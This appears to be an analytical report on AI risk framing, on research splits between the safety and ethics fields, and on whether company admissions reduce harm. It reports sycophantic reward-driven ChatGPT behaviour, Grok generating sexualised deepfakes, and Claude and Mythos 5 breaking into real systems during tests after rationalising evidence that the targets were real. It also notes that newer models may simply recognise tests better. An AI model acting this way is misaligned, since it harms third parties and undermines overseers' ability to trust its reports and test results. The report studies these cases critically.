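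A remedy for one kind of harm can also make another worse. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, studied constitutional AI, which trains models on written principles. Their results suggest that training a model to defer systematically to human authority makes it less of an existential risk but easier for a user to lead into other unsafe behaviour. A team that tested only for loss of control would count this training as a success, and another team would find the damage later, perhaps after release. Separate teams can avoid this by running each other's tests on every change.

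### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks from *accumulative* ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and kills people because they might switch it off. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

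She illustrates the second route with a story about the year 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals have hijacked household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation turns people against one another, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars. No single AI system threatens humanity in this story, and people might have coped with any one of these problems alone.

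Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is so interconnected that a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. But connections also help societies recover, and the pandemic did not cause a collapse. She acknowledges that the hypothesis still needs computer simulations and better ways to calculate how small risks combine. Her story makes it plausible that present harms could add up in this way, but does not show how likely that is.

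Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control without a final collapse, in which AI takes over work, culture and government, and institutions depend less on people and slowly stop serving them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that because no single system or event causes this kind of loss of control, much of the effort to manage it would have to happen in society, for example by making sure that people who cannot earn a living have what they need. On this view, supporting unemployed workers also reduces a long-term risk.

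Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts underestimate people's ability to fight back. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. For example, workers could strike, or voters could elect governments that restrict AI, long before either scenario had run its course. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account governments respond by watching them more closely. Jedlička still expects that people's reactions to the AI they think is coming could cause major conflict before it arrives.

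If Jedlička is right that resistance can change the outcome, people need to know what AI is already doing to them, and reporting present harms honestly would help against some long-term risks too. Not every present harm makes extinction more likely, and Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that it does. A novelist whose books a company used without permission deserves an answer even if the complaint has nothing to do with the survival of civilisation.

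Kasirzadeh's proposal keeps some of the separation. To deal with decisive risks, she wants central control over the development of the most advanced AI, similar to the international rules on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies that each watch one part of society and share their data, much as financial regulators look for trouble spreading between banks. She worries that separate frameworks leave gaps where risks build up unnoticed, which she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". Sharing data would reduce those gaps while leaving each body to its specialists.

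### Four distinctions in one

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that people use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things at once: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree, and a harm can be "near" on one and "long" on another.

| Example | AI required | Timing of effects | Certainty | Extremity |
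|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient wrong advice | Current | Immediate | High | Limited to a few people |
| Biased lending software widens inequality | Current | Over decades | Moderate | Large and hard to reverse |
| A swarm of agents hijacks the internet | Somewhat more advanced | Possibly within a year | Low | Very large, but people could recover |
| A superintelligent AI kills everyone | Much more advanced | Unknown | Low | Total |

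A researcher who works on "today's problems" might study the first case, and one who works on "long-term risk" might study the last. Both could easily overlook the second. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers may neglect this kind of question, about how current systems will affect society over a long period. They both work in that area, so they have an interest in drawing attention to it, but the gap follows from the definitions.

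Confusing the distinctions also leads people to rebut claims their opponents didn't make. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey showing that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed less about timing than about whether work on the danger was important and useful at that time.

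Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to state which distinction they mean and why they chose their priorities. The same advice would help a company that wants to separate its teams or documents by type of harm. It makes sense to separate harms by how certain they are, because well-documented harms call for different methods from speculative ones. Dividing them by date makes less sense now that the head of Anthropic has warned that the internet could be hijacked within a year.

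### When one list is better than two

A simple example shows how setting separate priorities can make efforts to reduce harm less effective. Suppose that three remedies cost the same and their effects can be added together. The figures are hypothetical, and those for future harm already account for its probability.

| Remedy | Reduction in present harm | Reduction in future harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
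| Human review of rejected loans | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A public database of AI failures | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Someone who considers only present harm ranks the loan reviews first, and someone who considers only future harm ranks DNA screening first. Both rank the database second, so if there is money for only one remedy, neither will pay for the database, although it does the most good when both kinds of harm are counted.

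Now suppose there is money for two remedies. Two separate offices with equal budgets would choose loan reviews and DNA screening, reducing each kind of harm by 6, for a total of 12. A joint office would choose the database and one of the others, for a total of 14, but one kind of harm would fall by 10 and the other by only 4. One group of potential victims would therefore be worse off than under separate offices, so people on either side could have a sensible reason to oppose a joint budget.

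Joining the lists does not help if there is enough money for all three remedies. It also does not help if the database reduces each kind of harm by 3 or less, because its total reduction is then no larger than the others'.

The result also depends on how much weight future harm gets. If a unit of future harm counts *w* times as much as a unit of present harm, the loan reviews are worth 6, the DNA screening 6*w* and the database 4 + 4*w*. The database is worth the most when *w* is between ½ and 2. Outside that range, a joint list with money for one remedy leads to the same choice as one of the separate lists. At a weight of 10, for example, DNA screening is worth 60 and the database 44.

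Much of the dispute is about this weight. Some people give future harm a high weight because they count all the generations that extinction would prevent. Others think a catastrophe is far less likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about the arguments for an AI catastrophe affect how much priority distant harms should have over immediate ones. If a sceptic thinks the catastrophe is only a tenth as likely as the table assumes, DNA screening is worth 0.6 and the database 4.4, so the loan reviews rank first with 6. Two people with such different estimates would still disagree after merging their lists.

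With money for two remedies, however, a joint list always includes the database, whatever weight it gives to long-term harm. Only one other remedy can rank above the database at a time, either the loan reviews when the weight is low or DNA screening when it is high. Even people who disagree strongly about the future therefore have a reason to look for remedies that reduce both kinds of harm. Their offices could stay separate, with each estimating how its proposals would affect the other kind of harm, and split the cost of the database.

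### How far apart are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in AI safety (controlling capable AI systems) write papers with researchers in AI ethics (fairness, accountability and present harms). They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they had an AI model remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

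They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classed authors the same way, using all of an author's papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. This figure is consistent with their other percentages only if it excludes every link that involves a mixed author. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. Those shares imply 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every link between the fields, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%,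 stay within a field.

Random pairing would put only about half of the specialists' links within a field, so they are separate. But the 83.1% figure does not describe the work of the 51% of authors who are not pure specialists. Some of these mixed authors bridge the fields, while others may have used an ethics keyword only once, since one keyword in a long list of safety papers is enough to be labeled mixed.

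Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the links between the fields depend on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 1% of authors appear on 58.0% of these chains. When they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 52.9%, so most of the dependence comes from a few prolific people who connect the whole network.

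Other results only partly fit the idea of two closed camps. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But that few links connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

The study excludes preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. People can also learn from work they didn't help write. Roytburg and Miller did not test whether mixed teams reduce more harm. They are right that the divide exists, but their recommendation of joint conferences and shared tests depends on the assumption that closing it would make AI safer.

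### What the two fields have in common

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on the same problems. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints. One author then labelled the risks and remedies in each paper from its title and abstract.

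Racial disparities and people's inability to challenge automated decisions came up almost only in ethics papers, while AI that improves itself came up almost only in safety papers. But researchers in both fields worried about models that nobody can explain, misleading tests, weak governance and malicious use. They also tried to work out how a system can learn what people value.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how the fields treat each other by having an AI model score papers from 1 to 4 on how seriously they engage with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far they combine the concerns of both. The researchers sorted the 3,536 papers whose full text was available into four groups.

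| Group | What the papers do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little of either | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Combine concerns without engaging with the other field's positions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Engage and combine | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Engage without combining, often to reject the other field's view | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A technical paper on why image recognition fails in bad light counts as disengaged if it never mentions ethics, though its writers may have had no reason to. The low number of confrontational papers is more informative, because it shows that open hostility is rare in the academic literature even though it is common in the public dispute.

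The classifications are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were.

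A second AI model analysed the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, and nobody checked its labels independently. About three-quarters of these papers, from either field, contained doubts about how much tests of AI can prove. A better way to check whether a test measures what it should would therefore be a good candidate for a shared remedy. The papers also include examples of conflicting safeguards, such as methods for reducing toxic language that made models more biased against marginalised groups. The fields overlap much more on values and governance than on engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attacks, a subject of about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

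Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the fields cooperate on particular problems rather than merge. They accept that separate communities can pursue independent ideas that a forced compromise would weaken, and that some disagreements about values should remain. They leave out funding and institutional power, which they say may be the main causes of the hostility.

### Who can hold up a release?

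Power matters more inside a company than in a university. Researchers in two academic fields can ignore each other's work and still publish, and a reader can combine their findings later. A company has to decide whether to release a model on a certain day, and a team's influence depends on whether it can change that decision.

A company could have two equally large and skilled safety teams and still treat their findings differently. One team tests whether the company's AI helps with biological weapons, and a bad result automatically stops the release. The other studies harm to vulnerable users and sends its results to the product managers. If both teams found a serious problem a week before launch, the company might fix the first before the release and put the second on a list for the next version. A study of co-authors would not detect this difference if the teams wrote every paper together.

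Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at who makes such decisions. Their findings apply to companies in one respect, because staff who never see each other's results can miss a shared remedy or a conflict between safeguards wherever they work. The academic case for independence applies less well, because an executive can close a separate team in a company, while a separate university field has its own journals and can survive being unpopular with neighbouring fields.

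Merging teams doesn't necessarily solve this. When Meta moved most of its Responsible AI staff into generative AI groups, they worked closer to the products but lost their own team. Anthropic merged three research teams, putting the study of jobs and the testing of dangerous abilities under one leader, but the merger did not create a threshold for findings about jobs like the one for biological weapons. A merger can leave the smaller subject with less influence than before unless that subject has a protected budget and its own route to the people who approve releases.

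Which decisions a team should influence also depends on the harm it studies. A team that studies self-harm could reasonably have the power to stop a release, because it can test the model beforehand and engineers can change how the model responds. Stopping one model would do little about job losses, so economists would need a say in other decisions, such as how quickly the company sells AI agents to employers and what it asks those employers to report about the jobs they cut.

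## Does admitting a harm lead to less of it?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT even though some of its expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Within days the company withdrew the update, called the release a mistake and promised to give such doubts more weight. If things improve after an admission like this, the admission may not be the cause. The public anger that leads a company to admit a fault can also lead it to fix the fault, and some companies admit a fault only once they have fixed it. To show that admissions help, someone outside the company would have to measure the harm before and after the admission, and preferably also at a company that admitted nothing. No AI case meets that standard, though several from 2025 and 2026 provide useful evidence.

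### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring its answers with several *reward signals* and adjusting the model to produce more high-scoring answers. In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

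Users were the first to document the fault in public. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI was also monitoring the update, and decided two days after finishing the release that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The programmer Simon Willison found the company's first explanation thin, but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) he was delighted with the longer account of 2 May, which reminded him of a good engineering report on a system failure.

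OpenAI admitted in that account that it had no test for flattery in its release process. It had released the update despite testers' unease because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. It now called that decision "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour also broke OpenAI's published rules for its models. OpenAI conceded that its product was at fault and announced a remedy, but it did not say whether anyone had been hurt or estimate how many people had received harmful answers. It wrote only that such behaviour "can raise safety concerns" about matters like mental health.

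Critics disagreed about the cause. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025) blames competition for market share, while the researcher Nathan Lambert, whom it quotes, thinks OpenAI made an honest technical mistake. OpenAI's account is compatible with both. The project also accuses OpenAI of seeing no need to monitor for flattery after release, but this seems to be a misreading, because the missing test was one OpenAI should have run before launch. The project has stronger evidence in its count of research papers, where only 4% of the leading AI companies' work on safety and reliability dealt with harms that appear once people are using a product.

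OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to stop a launch. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that, by its own measurements, flattering answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. In a study of 11 leading models the same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The problem had not gone away, but their comparison does not show whether OpenAI's models had improved.

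When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users missed the older model's warmth. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and did not remove it permanently until February 2026.

### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

The flattering update was in use for only a few days, but several families have blamed deaths on the ordinary version of GPT-4o. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, died two weeks before the update came out. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that it had sometimes failed to block content it should have.

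Two months later OpenAI published the estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), with figures for three kinds of distress. The company had updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. The test scores measure how often the model's answers met OpenAI's standards in conversations it had chosen for their difficulty.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Test score, August GPT-5 | Test score, updated GPT-5 | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
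|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even these small percentages represent many people. City AM's *ChatGPT* puts the first group at about 560,000 people a week, and each of the other two would be about 1.2 million.

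The shares are also very sensitive to errors, as OpenAI acknowledged. If 1,500 of every million users were planning suicide, a detection program that found 80% of them would count 1,200. If it also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users, it would add about 1,000 people. The company would then report 0.22% instead of 0.15%, and nearly half of the people counted would be false alarms. A slight change in the program could look like a large change in the number of people in crisis. OpenAI warned that its later figures might not be comparable with these.

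The evidence that ChatGPT's answers improved is stronger. OpenAI estimated that the update had made answers that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less common in real conversations, depending on the kind of distress. The clinicians' ratings also suggest an improvement, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and any two of them agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers. All of these figures describe ChatGPT's answers and don't show whether fewer users harmed themselves.

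One outside test suggests that OpenAI's models got worse before they got better. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and to the August version of GPT-5. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's answers harmful and 63 of GPT-5's, a difference small enough to be chance. OpenAI objected that the group had bypassed the ChatGPT app, which has additional safeguards, and had tested GPT-5 before the October update. Both objections are reasonable, but the August model also scored poorly on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had released it three months after promising to take such behaviour more seriously.

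The October publication did lead to one lasting change, new release tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. OpenAI published the first results in an addendum to GPT-5's system card. If OpenAI keeps the tests the same, outsiders will at least be able to compare one model with the next.

On 6 November seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI, four over suicides and three over delusions or other crises that they said ChatGPT had caused. That month OpenAI denied in court that it had caused the death of the Raines' son and pointed to his "misuse" of the chatbot. This did not strictly contradict its earlier admissions, because a safeguard can fail without causing a death. But although OpenAI had told the public how often users in general were in danger, it conceded nothing about his case.

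### Claude's break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the incident involving Hugging Face. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. The review began two days later, and by the next day Anthropic had identified three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, before any journalist or regulator found them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the cases. Anthropic had told Claude that the exercises were simulated and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. The company reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

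At first, Anthropic blamed these incidents more on how it had set up the tests than on Claude. On 9 September it withdrew that diagnosis. It now thought that Claude had explained away strong evidence that its targets were real, and had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied on Claude's account of its own beliefs. It also disclosed a fourth break-in that its first search had missed, which it found while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

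Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises the possibility that the July disclosure was partly marketing, and quotes an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins to OpenAI's one. Marketing would explain the July announcement better than the September correction, in which Anthropic withdrew an account that was more favorable to its product.

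According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also paused outside security tests of unreleased models, added monitoring that can stop a test while it is running, and asked its partners to keep such tests off the internet by default.

This is the only one of the four cases in which outsiders with deep access compared later models with the one at fault. In August, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed the attacks from the institute's own hacking exercise. Mythos 5 had carried out most of them. The institute's researchers then gave eight models 100 simulated exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 carried an attack on an uninvolved third party through to the last stage in 60% of runs, while three later Claude models did so in 1% or fewer.

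That would be a large improvement if the newer models behaved the same way when nobody was testing them. However, they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they had become safer or just better at recognising tests. Anthropic got a less favourable result for its newer models in a different simulation, where they took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The institute was not entirely independent either, since it was partly investigating its own failure. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the institute was right to disclose the incident but should have had purpose-built monitoring running from the start.

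Even if the improvement is real, the disclosure may not have caused it. Anthropic thinks changes to its training were probably responsible, and it had begun overhauling that training in April, three months before it told the public about any break-in. The admissions are more clearly connected to finding more incidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and the prospect of METR's review led to the discovery of the fourth case.

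### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026). The center estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 of children (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). It based its estimates on a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted. The estimate for children would correspond to only about 100 images in that sample, so chance alone could make it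 a fifth too high or too low.

xAI admitted very little. According to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026), it spoke of an "isolated" lapse and of "lapses in safeguards". Some of that wording came from Grok's own account, so it is unclear whether any person at the company wrote it. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors. Meanwhile Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities elsewhere opened investigations.

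Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that X limited Grok's image tool to paying users on 9 January, although the separate Grok app still offered it for free. On 14 January the company announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. It also said it would block images of real people in a state of undress where the law forbids them, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

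For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters then tested Grok with photographs, often warning that the person shown had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua. In a second round at the end of the month, it complied with 29 of 43. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the drop could easily be due to chance. Rival chatbots refused the same or similar requests. However, Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised images in the same volume, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) found that dozens of the hundreds of public links it checked on Grok's website led to sexualised images or videos.

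The Grok case shows that a company can reduce a harm while admitting hardly anything, if regulators and the public press it hard enough. But the improvement was greatest where outsiders could see and count the images. In private conversations, where only xAI could count them, Grok's behavior mostly stayed the same. If xAI had admitted more, the public would at least have known how much was happening there.

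### What happened when hospitals admitted errors

Few measurements exist for AI, so evidence from older industries is useful. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors before anyone sued. When a patient suffered harm, staff investigated and explained what had happened. The hospitals apologised and offered compensation if they were at fault, but if they believed the care had been sound, they told the patient so and defended their staff in court.

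Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) examined 1,131 claims against the Michigan hospitals from 1995 to 2007. After the programme was fully in place, new claims per 100,000 patient visits fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month, or 36%, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, or 65%. Cases also ended sooner, and the average monthly cost of liability fell by about 59%.

This contradicts the fear that honesty invites ruinous lawsuits, but the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. It also counted claims rather than injuries, so patients might have suffered just as many errors but been less angry about them. A later study of a similar programme at the University of Illinois, by Bruce Lambert and colleagues (2016), comes a little closer to measuring safety. Claims fell by half, while the number of incidents staff reported nearly doubled. Staff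 had probably become more open rather than more careless, and a hospital can only correct the mistakes it hears about. Anthropic's rising count of break-ins should be read just as charitably.

Most American states have *apology laws*, which prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. In many of these states, the law protects expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. In an early study, Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu (2011) compared states before and after they passed such laws and found that serious cases settled faster and for less money. But their data covered only claims that ended in a payment.

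Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019) used eight years of an insurer's records covering 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty, including claims that ended without a payment. Among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, apology laws made lawsuits more likely and raised the average payment. For surgeons, they made no substantial difference. One likely reason is that patients learn from an apology that something went wrong, and if they aren't offered money, they can get it only by suing. Michigan's hospitals gave patients the explanation and the money together.

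### Why restaurant grades are a weaker example than they seemed

Michigan's hospitals chose to disclose, but from January 1998 restaurants in Los Angeles had to display an inspector's grade of A, B or C where customers could see it. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

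Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) overturned the last and most important of these findings when they repeated the analysis with better data. They noticed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades began. Illness fell afterwards because the outbreak ended, and it also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading.

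Grades can also become uninformative. In an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, Ho (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a good score barely predicted how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection, and disputes over grades drew inspectors away from more dangerous kitchens. The grades may still have improved scores in Los Angeles. But scores can improve because kitchens are cleaner or because owners and inspectors have learned what earns an A. AI companies' test results have the same weakness when models can recognise a test.

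### What AI companies lack

Disclosure worked best in Michigan, where the hospital knew whom it had hurt, told that person and paid. Anthropic knew which organisations its models had entered, notified them and offered to help with repairs. xAI could have traced many of the women in Grok's images through the accounts that posted the images or the women's photographs. OpenAI can reach a user in distress during the conversation, but bereaved families have had to go to court. Nobody knows whom to tell about jobs that employers never advertised.

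The hospital also bore most of the cost of its mistakes, so preventing them saved money. AI companies bear a much smaller share of the cost of the harms critics raise. The lawsuits against OpenAI may change that for self-harm, and a few large awards would give every chatbot company a financial reason to prevent the next case. Such awards would also give companies a reason to say less about harm until they had settled any lawsuits against them, as OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's lawsuit suggests.

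Restaurants are graded by inspectors, however imperfect, while AI companies mostly grade themselves. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* notes that people know about the harms of deployed AI mainly from ad hoc investigative reporting. Companies have also set the terms for outside reviewers. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review of the misalignment section of the company's August risk report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expected later reviews to have different terms. AI Disclosures Project proposes giving researchers, auditors and regulators increasing levels of access to records of how people use AI and what the systems do. Access like this would let an outsider repeat OpenAI's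 count of users in crisis.

A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can eat at another restaurant. Chatbot users can switch almost as easily, but they have no comparable grade to check, and some of GPT-4o's most attached users wanted the flattering product. The women in Grok's images were not the customers, so they could not respond by switching.

### When an admission takes the place of a remedy

Admitting a harm can do damage if it makes people feel that they have dealt with the problem. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), volunteers guessed how much money a jar of coins held, with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, suggesting about $24 on average instead of $20. The guessers did not discount the advice enough, and their guesses rose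 from about $17 to $18. The advisers may have felt that the warning made it acceptable to exaggerate. Nobody has tested whether AI companies react in the same way, and a company with a reputation to protect has more to lose than a volunteer in a laboratory.

Before the break-ins, Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in its system cards. It knew, for example, that an earlier model had searched for users' passwords and other login details. Publishing this did not lead Anthropic to test for the combination of circumstances that later let its models attack real systems, or to check that its test environments were sealed. Readers of the system cards could easily have assumed that the faults described there were under control.

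Publishing a number can also make a harm seem normal. OpenAI introduced its October estimates by saying that mental distress exists in every society, so some of its many users will show it. That is true, and a fair warning against blaming ChatGPT for every crisis among its users. But a reader who sees 0.15% beside that sentence may conclude that the figure is just what they should expect. Only repeated counts made in the same way, with separate figures for ChatGPT's good and bad answers, could show whether it is helping or harming those users.

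A partial remedy can also reduce the pressure on a company to do more. When X limited Grok's image tool to paying users, it could say it had acted, but it had also made the ability to undress strangers in images a paid feature. The British government immediately raised that objection, and X announced broader restrictions within a week. If critics had accepted the paywall as sufficient, X would have had less reason to go further.

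## What should a safety statement say about present harms?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each decided for themselves how much to admit about their products' failures in 2025 and 2026, and where to do so. A company that wanted to do better could cover present-day harms and long-term risks in one statement, publish separate documents that refer to each other, add a report on how its products harm the public, or say less about long-term risk and more about the product it sells.

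### Four options and their advocates

The case for a single statement rests on the idea that every list of risks reflects choices about what to include. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that companies treat risk as an objective property of a model, although people chose which harms to name and measure. When a company describes risk as a technical problem, readers discuss technical fixes and neglect rights, accountability and remedies. Domino and Weedon write about the public conversation, not the layout of documents, but a single statement would make a company's choices easier to see. If Anthropic had described job cuts by its customers in the same chapter as its cost-benefit test, readers would have noticed that the test left out those cuts.

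Covering present harms and long-term risks in a single statement makes it long, though. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus, which covers topics from weapons to data centers, is as long as a novel.

Separate documents avoid this. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers publish a safety framework, a system card for each covered model or major new capability, and a risk report at least every six months. The proposal focuses on four catastrophic risks, so present harms would need documents of their own. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Tanjaya and Pratt propose four kinds of information that such documents could include, from usage data to user feedback, and they later rated developers on the same four. They write that companies publish so little of this information because no standards exist, the data is hard to share, and companies have little incentive to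 try. They want governments to consider rules on the subject and to draw up plans for national monitoring.

This arrangement would serve specialists well, but most readers never open the second document, so a company can put the main finding next to the reference. For example, a risk report that refers readers to another document about self-harm could state in the same sentence what share of users are in danger.

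Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a Public Risk Statement. He describes the prospectus as a correction to the railway manias, which taught investors to ask what could go wrong for them, and he thinks AI calls for a second document on what could go wrong for everybody else. He argues that Anthropic has an obligation to file one because it is a public benefit corporation. The statement would begin with work, and Anthropic would have to report who checks AI when it guides decisions and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that shareholders should want to know this too, because harms that other people bear today may become costs for the company later.

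This proposal is attractive because nobody has to compare a lost job with a pandemic before deciding whether a safety statement should cover the job. However, Anthropic doesn't know how much time a hospital gives its staff to check Claude's work. It would have to ask its customers, and could publish how many refused to answer. Chakravorti's legal argument also doesn't apply to Google, Microsoft or Meta, which are ordinary corporations, so a rule for the whole industry would need a new law.

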